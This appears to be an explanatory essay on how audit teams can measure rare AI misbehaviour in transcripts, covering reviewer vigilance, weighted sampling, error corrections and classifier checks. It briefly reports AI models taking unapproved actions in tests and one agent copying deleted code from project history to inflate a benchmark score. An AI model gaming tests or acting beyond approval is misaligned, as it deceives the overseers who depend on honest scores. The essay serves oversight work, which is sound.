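Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists several of these attempts. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing half the items at a time. In other experiments, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but they did not search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets. Similarly, if an audit team makes reviewers keep each transcript open for two minutes, they may not spend all of that time reading.

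Marking the places to check has worked better, at least for targets that are hard to see. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, drew a yellow box around every letter in a noisy display. People missed fewer of the faintest targets, mainly because they looked at places they would otherwise have skipped. The boxes made no clear difference for more visible targets. Half the displays contained a target, so the experiment does not show whether boxes would help when targets are rare. Reading software could outline each action an agent took so that a reviewer would not scroll past one in a long block of text. This is also an inference from experiments with images.

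### Cameras, rewards and false scores

Other researchers have tried to make searchers more motivated. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had students search for tools among everyday objects, once with two cameras recording them and once without. The students believed a stranger would later analyze the recordings. The results cover 97 students.

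| Prevalence | Misses without cameras | Misses with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 16.5% |
| 2% | 33.4% | 30.7% |

The cameras reduced misses overall, but the reduction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). They slightly lowered the criterion and had no significant effect on false alarms. People still missed about five times as many targets when targets were rare. Recording reviewers all day would be very intrusive for such a small gain.

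Rewards can have a larger effect, though the evidence is mixed. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, online participants looked for three kinds of target and earned points toward a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Prevalence still influenced participants more than the points did. The paper also cites a study in which higher rewards restored detection of rare targets, and two others with contradictory findings.

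Paying reviewers only for the misbehavior they find would encourage them to report everything, so a team would also have to penalize false alarms. If 2,040 conversations included 40 seeds and two real targets, the rule for the best cut-off implies that a miss would have to cost the reviewer about 48 times as much as a false alarm to bring that cut-off back to the midpoint.

Kunar and colleagues tested ways to motivate people without money in five experiments. In the first, 60 people with no medical training searched 500 mammogram images, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, some of them read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing around 40%, a figure that was invented. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group that received no scores, but they gave more false alarms and their d′ did not change. Telling people that they were doing better than average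 made no difference.

The researchers gave people false scores for both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both, but misses did not fall and false alarms rose. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not people searching mammograms. Kunar and colleagues had expected that the medical task might already motivate people somewhat. Yet in the last experiment, people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the search. A similar briefing would be easy to add to an audit, although the radiologists in Evans's clinic presumably knew what was at stake and still missed 30% of cancers.

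False scores are a poor choice for an audit even if they work, because they deceive reviewers about their own competence. Reviewers who discover the deception have reason to doubt every later score, including the true ones they need to act on. An audit of whether an AI deceives people would also be hard to defend if it relied on deceiving its own staff.

A team that plants seeds can give reviewers true scores instead of invented ones. Mackworth's observers did better when they were told how they were performing, but none of these experiments tested whether a true but unflattering score reduces misses of rare targets as much as an invented one.

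## Enriched samples and the errors they leave in audit figures

An enriched sample makes targets more common by using real conversations. Whatever reviewers find therefore also counts toward the team's estimate of how often the AI misbehaves, whereas they learn nothing about the AI from finding seeded positives, which were planted for them to find.

To draw such a sample, the team first gives every conversation a suspicion score, using a classifier or a tool that groups similar behavior. It selects more of the high-scoring conversations but leaves every conversation some chance of selection and records that chance. It then shuffles suspicious and ordinary conversations together and hides the scores from reviewers. Finally, it weights each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a case found in a conversation with a one in ten chance counts as ten.

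The earlier example of 100,000 conversations with 100 targets shows how the weights work. All the numbers are illustrative. A classifier flags 1,000 conversations containing 80 of the 100 targets. Reviewers then read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| All targets | 80 | 20 |
| Conversations read | 500 | 500 |
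| Targets expected among those read | 40 | 0.1 |
| Weight of each finding | 2 | 198 |
| Average contribution to the estimate | 80 | 20 |

Targets make up about 4% of this queue, 40 times their share of the full stream. A team that forgot the weights would report a rate of 4%. If the team applied the weights and its reviewers made no mistakes, its estimates would average the correct 100 targets over many such audits.

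A single audit's estimate will rarely be close to that average. In about 90% of audits, the 500 unflagged conversations contain no target and the estimate is around 80. In most of the others, they contain one and the estimate is about 278. If a reviewer misses a target, the estimate falls by two if the target was flagged and by 198 if it was not.

Enrichment probably helps reviewers least with these unflagged targets. The classifier missed them, so they may be subtle. Reviewers may also guess from a conversation's subject whether it came from the suspicious group. In the experiment by Godwin and colleagues, people who knew that a display rarely contained a T were less likely to report one after looking at it. If this carries over to transcripts, which is an inference, reviewers might read hacking exercises closely and skim recipes, even though 4% of the whole queue are targets.

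False alarms among unflagged conversations carry the same large weight. One mistaken report in 500 would add 198 to the estimate and roughly triple it. A second person should check every finding reported in an unflagged conversation, although this won't catch anything the first reviewer missed.

### How much to enrich

The mix that keeps reviewers alert differs from the mix that gives the most precise estimate. The table compares ways to allocate 1,000 readings in the same example, assuming perfect reviewers. The true number of targets is 100, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated number.

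| Flagged read | Unflagged read | Experienced prevalence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (random sample) | 990 | 0.1% | 99 |
| 160 | 840 | 1.3% | 52 |
| 500 | 500 | 4.0% | 63 |
| 900 | 100 | 7.2% | 141 |

The most precise option has an experienced prevalence of 1.3%, which is low enough to cause many misses in laboratory experiments. Reading 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations reduces precision somewhat but triples experienced prevalence. Reading 900 flagged conversations gives a worse estimate than a random sample, because each finding in an unflagged conversation then counts as 990 findings.

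Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of views go to posts that break the site's rules. Instead of dividing posts into flagged and unflagged, it gives each post a sampling weight:

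weight = views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The small positive number ε keeps every post eligible for sampling, and γ controls how strongly sampling is weighted toward suspicious posts. With γ at 1, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6.0 to 11.4 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone, depending on the policy.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 posts, 0.5% of which broke the rules. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At a γ of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at a γ of 1. Making the risk scores less accurate widened the intervals by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average. A mediocre classifier therefore doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the people or models that label the sample are right.

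### A few findings that stand for thousands

Published audits show that an estimate can depend heavily on a few unflagged cases. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* examined 1.5 million messages for possible user hostility toward a chatbot. Its detectors flagged 3.00% of them. An AI judge labeled samples from each group of flagged messages, and the researchers used the share judged genuine to lower the estimate to 0.90%, or about 13,500 messages.

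One person read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four missed cases, or 13.8%, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. About 95% of all messages had no flag, so that rate would mean nearly 200,000 missed cases, or about 78,000 at the low end of the interval. These figures are only loosely comparable with the estimate of 13,500 (0.90%), because the missed cases fell under a broader definition of mistreatment. But that estimate doesn't include any cases the detectors missed, and reading a few hundred more unflagged messages would have improved it more than checking more flagged ones.

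Large weights also widened the interval in *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests AI models that can use software tools. An AI judge classified 94.8% of 16,822 responses as harmful. One person then checked 83 responses from the judge's four categories, and the researchers weighted the results by category size. This lowered the estimate to 82.5%, with an interval from 69% to 93%. Harmful responses were common in this test, so the person was not searching for rare targets, but a few disagreements with the judge still strongly affected the estimate.

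### Hit rates that do not carry over

A team that knows its reviewers' hit rate can correct for misses by dividing the number of targets found by that rate. The correction works only if reviewers find the same share of targets in the audit as they did in the test.

In *Context Bias*, Egglin and Feinstein (1996) asked six radiologists to judge the same 24 X-ray images of lung arteries twice, at least eight weeks apart. Eight of the images showed a blood clot. The researchers added 16 images with clots to one reading, which raised the prevalence to 60%, and 16 without clots to the other, which lowered it to 20%. The radiologists found 75% of the clots in the original 24 images at the higher prevalence and 60% at the lower. Differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap because the images were the same, but a test with eight clots gives only a rough estimate of its size.

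The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues studied showed a similar gap, missing 12% of cancers in a test session and 30% in the clinic. Suppose an audit team's reviewers likewise find 88% of targets in an enriched set but only 70% in the full stream. If they read conversations containing 100 targets, they will find 70. Dividing by 0.88 to correct for misses gives an estimate of about 80, which is still 20% too low. Applying these figures to transcripts is an inference, but any difference between the two hit rates would distort the correction in the same way.

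Hit rates can also differ because the targets differ. Medical tests often find a larger share of sick people where a disease is common, and they tend to give more false alarms there too, though analyses agree more about the extra false alarms than about the higher hit rate. A specialist hospital, for example, may have a higher hit rate because more of its patients have advanced disease, which is easier to detect, rather than because the disease is more common there.

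In an enriched audit, flagged targets may be easier to detect, as advanced disease is. Suppose reviewers find 88% of flagged targets but only 40% of unflagged ones. Almost every target in the queue is flagged, so the team would measure a hit rate of 88%. After weighting, the reviewers' findings would represent about 78 of the 100 targets, and dividing by 0.88 to correct for missed targets would raise the estimate to only 89.

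Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts when feedback followed every answer. The hit rate may therefore drop more in a study with such feedback than in an audit without it.

Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring error rates on a random subsample of the same weighted sample used for the estimate. This keeps the mix of easy and hard cases realistic, but a small subsample will contain hardly any unflagged targets. An audit team could add seeded positives that its classifier does not flag.

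When reviewers also give false alarms, a correction published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 accounts for both kinds of error:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, the hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Reviewers would report about 0.17% of conversations, and the formula would recover the true rate. But if the team believed the false-alarm rate was 0.05%, the formula would give an estimated true rate of 0.17%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the team would need about 15,000 harmless transcripts, or 500 hours of reading.

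Dobi and colleagues consider false alarms a bigger threat than misses when they estimate the rate of a rare violation. A hit rate of 70% can lower the estimate by at most 30%, while a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can double it when the true rate is 0.1%. They wrote the instructions for their AI labeler mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping its hit rate above a minimum. An audit team looking for serious incidents would care more about reducing misses.

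### What zero findings rule out

The limits given earlier for audits that find nothing come from a general formula. If reviewers read n randomly chosen transcripts, find a share h of the targets and give no false alarms, the chance that they report nothing at a true rate of p is (1 − p × h)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For rare targets, it is approximately:

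p = 3 / (n × h)

The table applies the formula to an illustrative audit of 3,000 transcripts.

| Hit rate | Highest plausible rate after zero findings | Transcripts needed to lower it to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 70% | 0.14% | about 4,300 |
| 40% | 0.25% | 7,500 |

The lower hit rates may be more realistic here, because reviewers who find nothing in 3,000 transcripts have had almost no reason to expect a target. The hit rate for the rarest items in the airport security game was 27%, which would put the limit at 0.37%, though that hit rate is extreme and comes from searches of images.

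*Propensity Inference* (2026) reports tests of whether AI models would take actions that nobody had approved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded cases in nine of 11 test environments, with 182 to 503 runs in each of the nine. Zero cases in 503 runs rules out only rates above 0.6%, and zero in 182 rules out only rates above 1.6%. If the researchers' classification caught 70% of cases, those limits would rise to about 0.9% and 2.3%. The model could therefore still take an unapproved action about once every 200 runs in these environments.

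Enrichment can weaken the conclusion from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose reviewers find no misbehavior in the 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations from the earlier example, and assume again that they miss nothing. That result is still compatible with a rate of 0.6% among all unflagged conversations, which make up nearly all conversations. The team could therefore rule out only overall rates above about 0.6%, twice the limit from 1,000 random conversations.

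The team can claim a much lower limit if it trusts the classifier. If the 1,000 flagged conversations held five targets, the chance that all five were in the half nobody read would be about 3%, so the flagged set probably holds four or fewer. If the classifier flags 80% of targets, the full 100,000 conversations would contain at most about five, a rate of 0.005%. This limit is more than 100 times lower than 0.6%, and it depends entirely on the classifier's assumed hit rate. A company that reports it should say how it measured that hit rate.

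People cannot read enough random transcripts to measure the rarest behaviors. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring a behavior with a probability of one in 100,000 may take about a million responses, which would take 33,000 hours to read at two minutes each. A behavior ten times rarer could still occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model. The paper proposes enriching the sample while the model is writing, by spending more of the sampling on partly written responses that are informative about the rare event. This method can estimate how often a model would produce the event in a test, but someone has to define the event first.

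### Trends that look too steep

An audit can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a company trains a new model and the true rate of misbehavior falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. Because targets are now rarer, the reviewers' hit rate falls from 80% to 60%.

| | Old model | New model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1% | 0.1% | 10-fold |
| Reported rate, no false alarms | 0.80% | 0.06% | 13-fold |
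| Reported rate, false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 0.90% | 0.16% | 5.6-fold |

If there are no false alarms, the audit records a thirteenfold fall. If the company later released a worse model, and prevalence and the hit rate returned to their old values, the audit would record a thirteenfold rise. These figures are illustrative, but the recorded change will be larger than the true change whenever the hit rate falls along with prevalence.

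A steady false-alarm rate has the opposite effect, hiding some of the improvement, because it adds the same amount to both reports. This can outweigh the effect of the change in the hit rate, as in the last row of the table. Prevalence-induced concept change would hide even more of the improvement. Readers can therefore learn little from the size of a reported fall unless the company also reports how its reviewers' errors changed.

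Dobi and colleagues treat unexpected rises as suspect until specialists have checked the violations that most influence the estimate. An unexpected fall deserves the same suspicion, but if reviewers have begun to miss more violations, checking the reported ones won't reveal that. Someone would have to reread transcripts that reviewers labeled harmless.

A team could avoid much of the problem by shuffling old and new conversations into one queue and hiding the dates and model names. Reviewers would then expect targets equally often in both groups and should find a similar share of the targets in each. The ratio between the two groups' measured misbehavior rates would be about right even if nobody knew the hit rate, unless the new model's misbehavior was harder to recognize. Nobody seems to have tested this with transcripts.

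Changing the classifier can also create false trends if the team keeps using the old weights. When Pinterest updates the model that produces its risk scores, its researchers estimate the rate with both the old and new versions. The two estimates should agree within the margin of error, even if their intervals differ in width.

### Classifiers that reviewers have to grade

If reviewers miss targets at random, a classifier's hit rate measured against their labels will still be right on average, but it will be too high if the reviewers tend to miss the same targets as the classifier.

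Suppose a classifier flags 80 of 100 targets, and reviewers who read every conversation find 70 of the 100. The table shows how the measured hit rate depends on which 30 targets the reviewers miss.

| Targets reviewers miss | Found among the 80 flagged | Found among the 20 unflagged | Classifier's measured hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier's misses | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| Mostly the same ones | 66 | 4 | 94% |
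| Mostly different ones | 52 | 18 | 74% |

The classifier and the reviewers could miss the same targets because they share a weakness, such as overlooking what an agent failed to mention. The review process can also create shared misses. If reviewers read flagged and unflagged conversations in separate queues, they may have a lower hit rate in the unflagged queue because targets are rare there. For example, if the classifier flags 80 of 100 targets, and reviewers find 80% of the flagged targets but 50% of the unflagged ones, they would find 64 and 10. The classifier would then appear to catch 86% of targets instead of 80%. Shuffling the conversations together should reduce this problem.

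Leaving out the weights creates a larger error. An enriched sample of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations would contain, on average, 40 targets that the classifier flagged and 0.1 that it missed. The unweighted hit rate would be nearly 100%, when the true figure is 80%. About nine in ten such samples would contain no missed targets, and their estimated hit rate would be 100% even with the weights.

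Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, tested detectors for eight AI behaviors that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions. Because the behaviors were rare, the researchers selected 644 responses to include more positive cases, and one person labeled them. AI labels matched that person's 92.4% of the time. The researchers state that this figure describes their sample, not AI responses in general.

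Akpinar and colleagues' best detector, which combined a simple classifier with an AI judge, had an average hit rate of 76% on labeled responses held back for testing. When they applied their detectors to real conversations, people checked only the flagged responses, so they could estimate precision but not the hit rate or how common the behaviors were. Checking only flagged responses takes little work, and many companies are probably tempted to stop there. The researchers had also set the simple classifier's cut-off to keep at least 90% of the positive cases in a labeled set. If real cases are subtler than those in the set, the same cut-off will keep a smaller share of them.

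A classifier's errors can distort a study's conclusions even when it agrees well with people. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined language models that label hostile comments in online discussions. The models' errors made it look as if addressing someone as "you" led to more hostility. Good overall agreement with human labels did not reveal this, and correcting for the models' average error rates did not fix it, because the distortion depended on where in the conversation the errors fell. An audit of whether misbehavior increases late in long sessions could have the same problem if its classifier makes more mistakes there. The researchers recommend using the model to choose which comments people should label, then basing the conclusion on the human labels.

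Human labels are a sound reference only if the labelers don't share a bias. Epping and colleagues found, with rare blast cells, that a majority vote can make a shared bias worse. Pinterest compares its AI labeler with the majority vote of three people, which should remove many random mistakes but would preserve a bias that most of the three shared.

Errors can also pass unnoticed from one measurement to the next. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a cheaper measure of rule-breaking content that its developers calibrated against AI labels. They point out that both measures share any error in those labels, so the error does not affect the comparison between them. The comparison therefore cannot reveal the error. Similarly, if an audit team trains a classifier on its reviewers' labels, close agreement between the classifier and the reviewers does not show that either is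 right.

A more informative test would have a third person reread every case where the reviewer and classifier disagree, and a random sample of those where both answered "no". If the classifier caught a target the reviewer missed, the team would then count it as a correct detection instead of a false alarm. But so few unflagged conversations contain a target that the team would still need seeded positives to learn much about the targets both miss.

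### Searching for unfamiliar misbehavior

A classifier can only enrich a sample with the kinds of misbehavior it recognizes. *Hodoscope* describes a tool for finding other kinds by comparing groups of AI agents, such as different models taking the same test. An AI model first summarizes each action in general terms, so that searches for the same kind of information in different projects get similar descriptions. The tool then places similar actions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. People review examples from those areas and decide whether anything is wrong.

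On Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite deleted code, the researchers noticed that MiniMax-M2.5 often consulted the project's history. The history still contained the deleted code, and the model was copying it. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. An AI judge might have missed the copying. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick on another test, it described the action as routine until they told it about the problem.

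The tool can also rank actions for review. The researchers measured how many actions someone would have to inspect to reach the first confirmed case.

| Test | Average position of first case, tool's order | Average position, random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |

These results imply that reviewers would do 6 to 23 times less work before finding the first real case. They would also avoid a long run of harmless actions, which might help them stay alert. The researchers did not test whether people miss fewer targets as a result.

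The position of the first case in the tool's order doesn't show how many cases remain. Each action's chance of selection is also unknown, so a team cannot weight the findings to estimate a rate. The method works poorly without a comparison group or when every group misbehaves equally often, and behavior that appears in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster. The cases in the researchers' tests were much more common, making up 1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench, for example.

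A team can still use such a tool to discover a new kind of misbehavior, add it to the written definition, then draw a weighted sample to estimate how common it is. The team can also give examples to an AI judge, but should retest the judge afterwards. Six examples helped two older models detect cheating on ImpossibleBench but made a newer one, GPT-5.4-mini, worse. Its hit rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it focused on the kinds of cheating in the examples and missed others.
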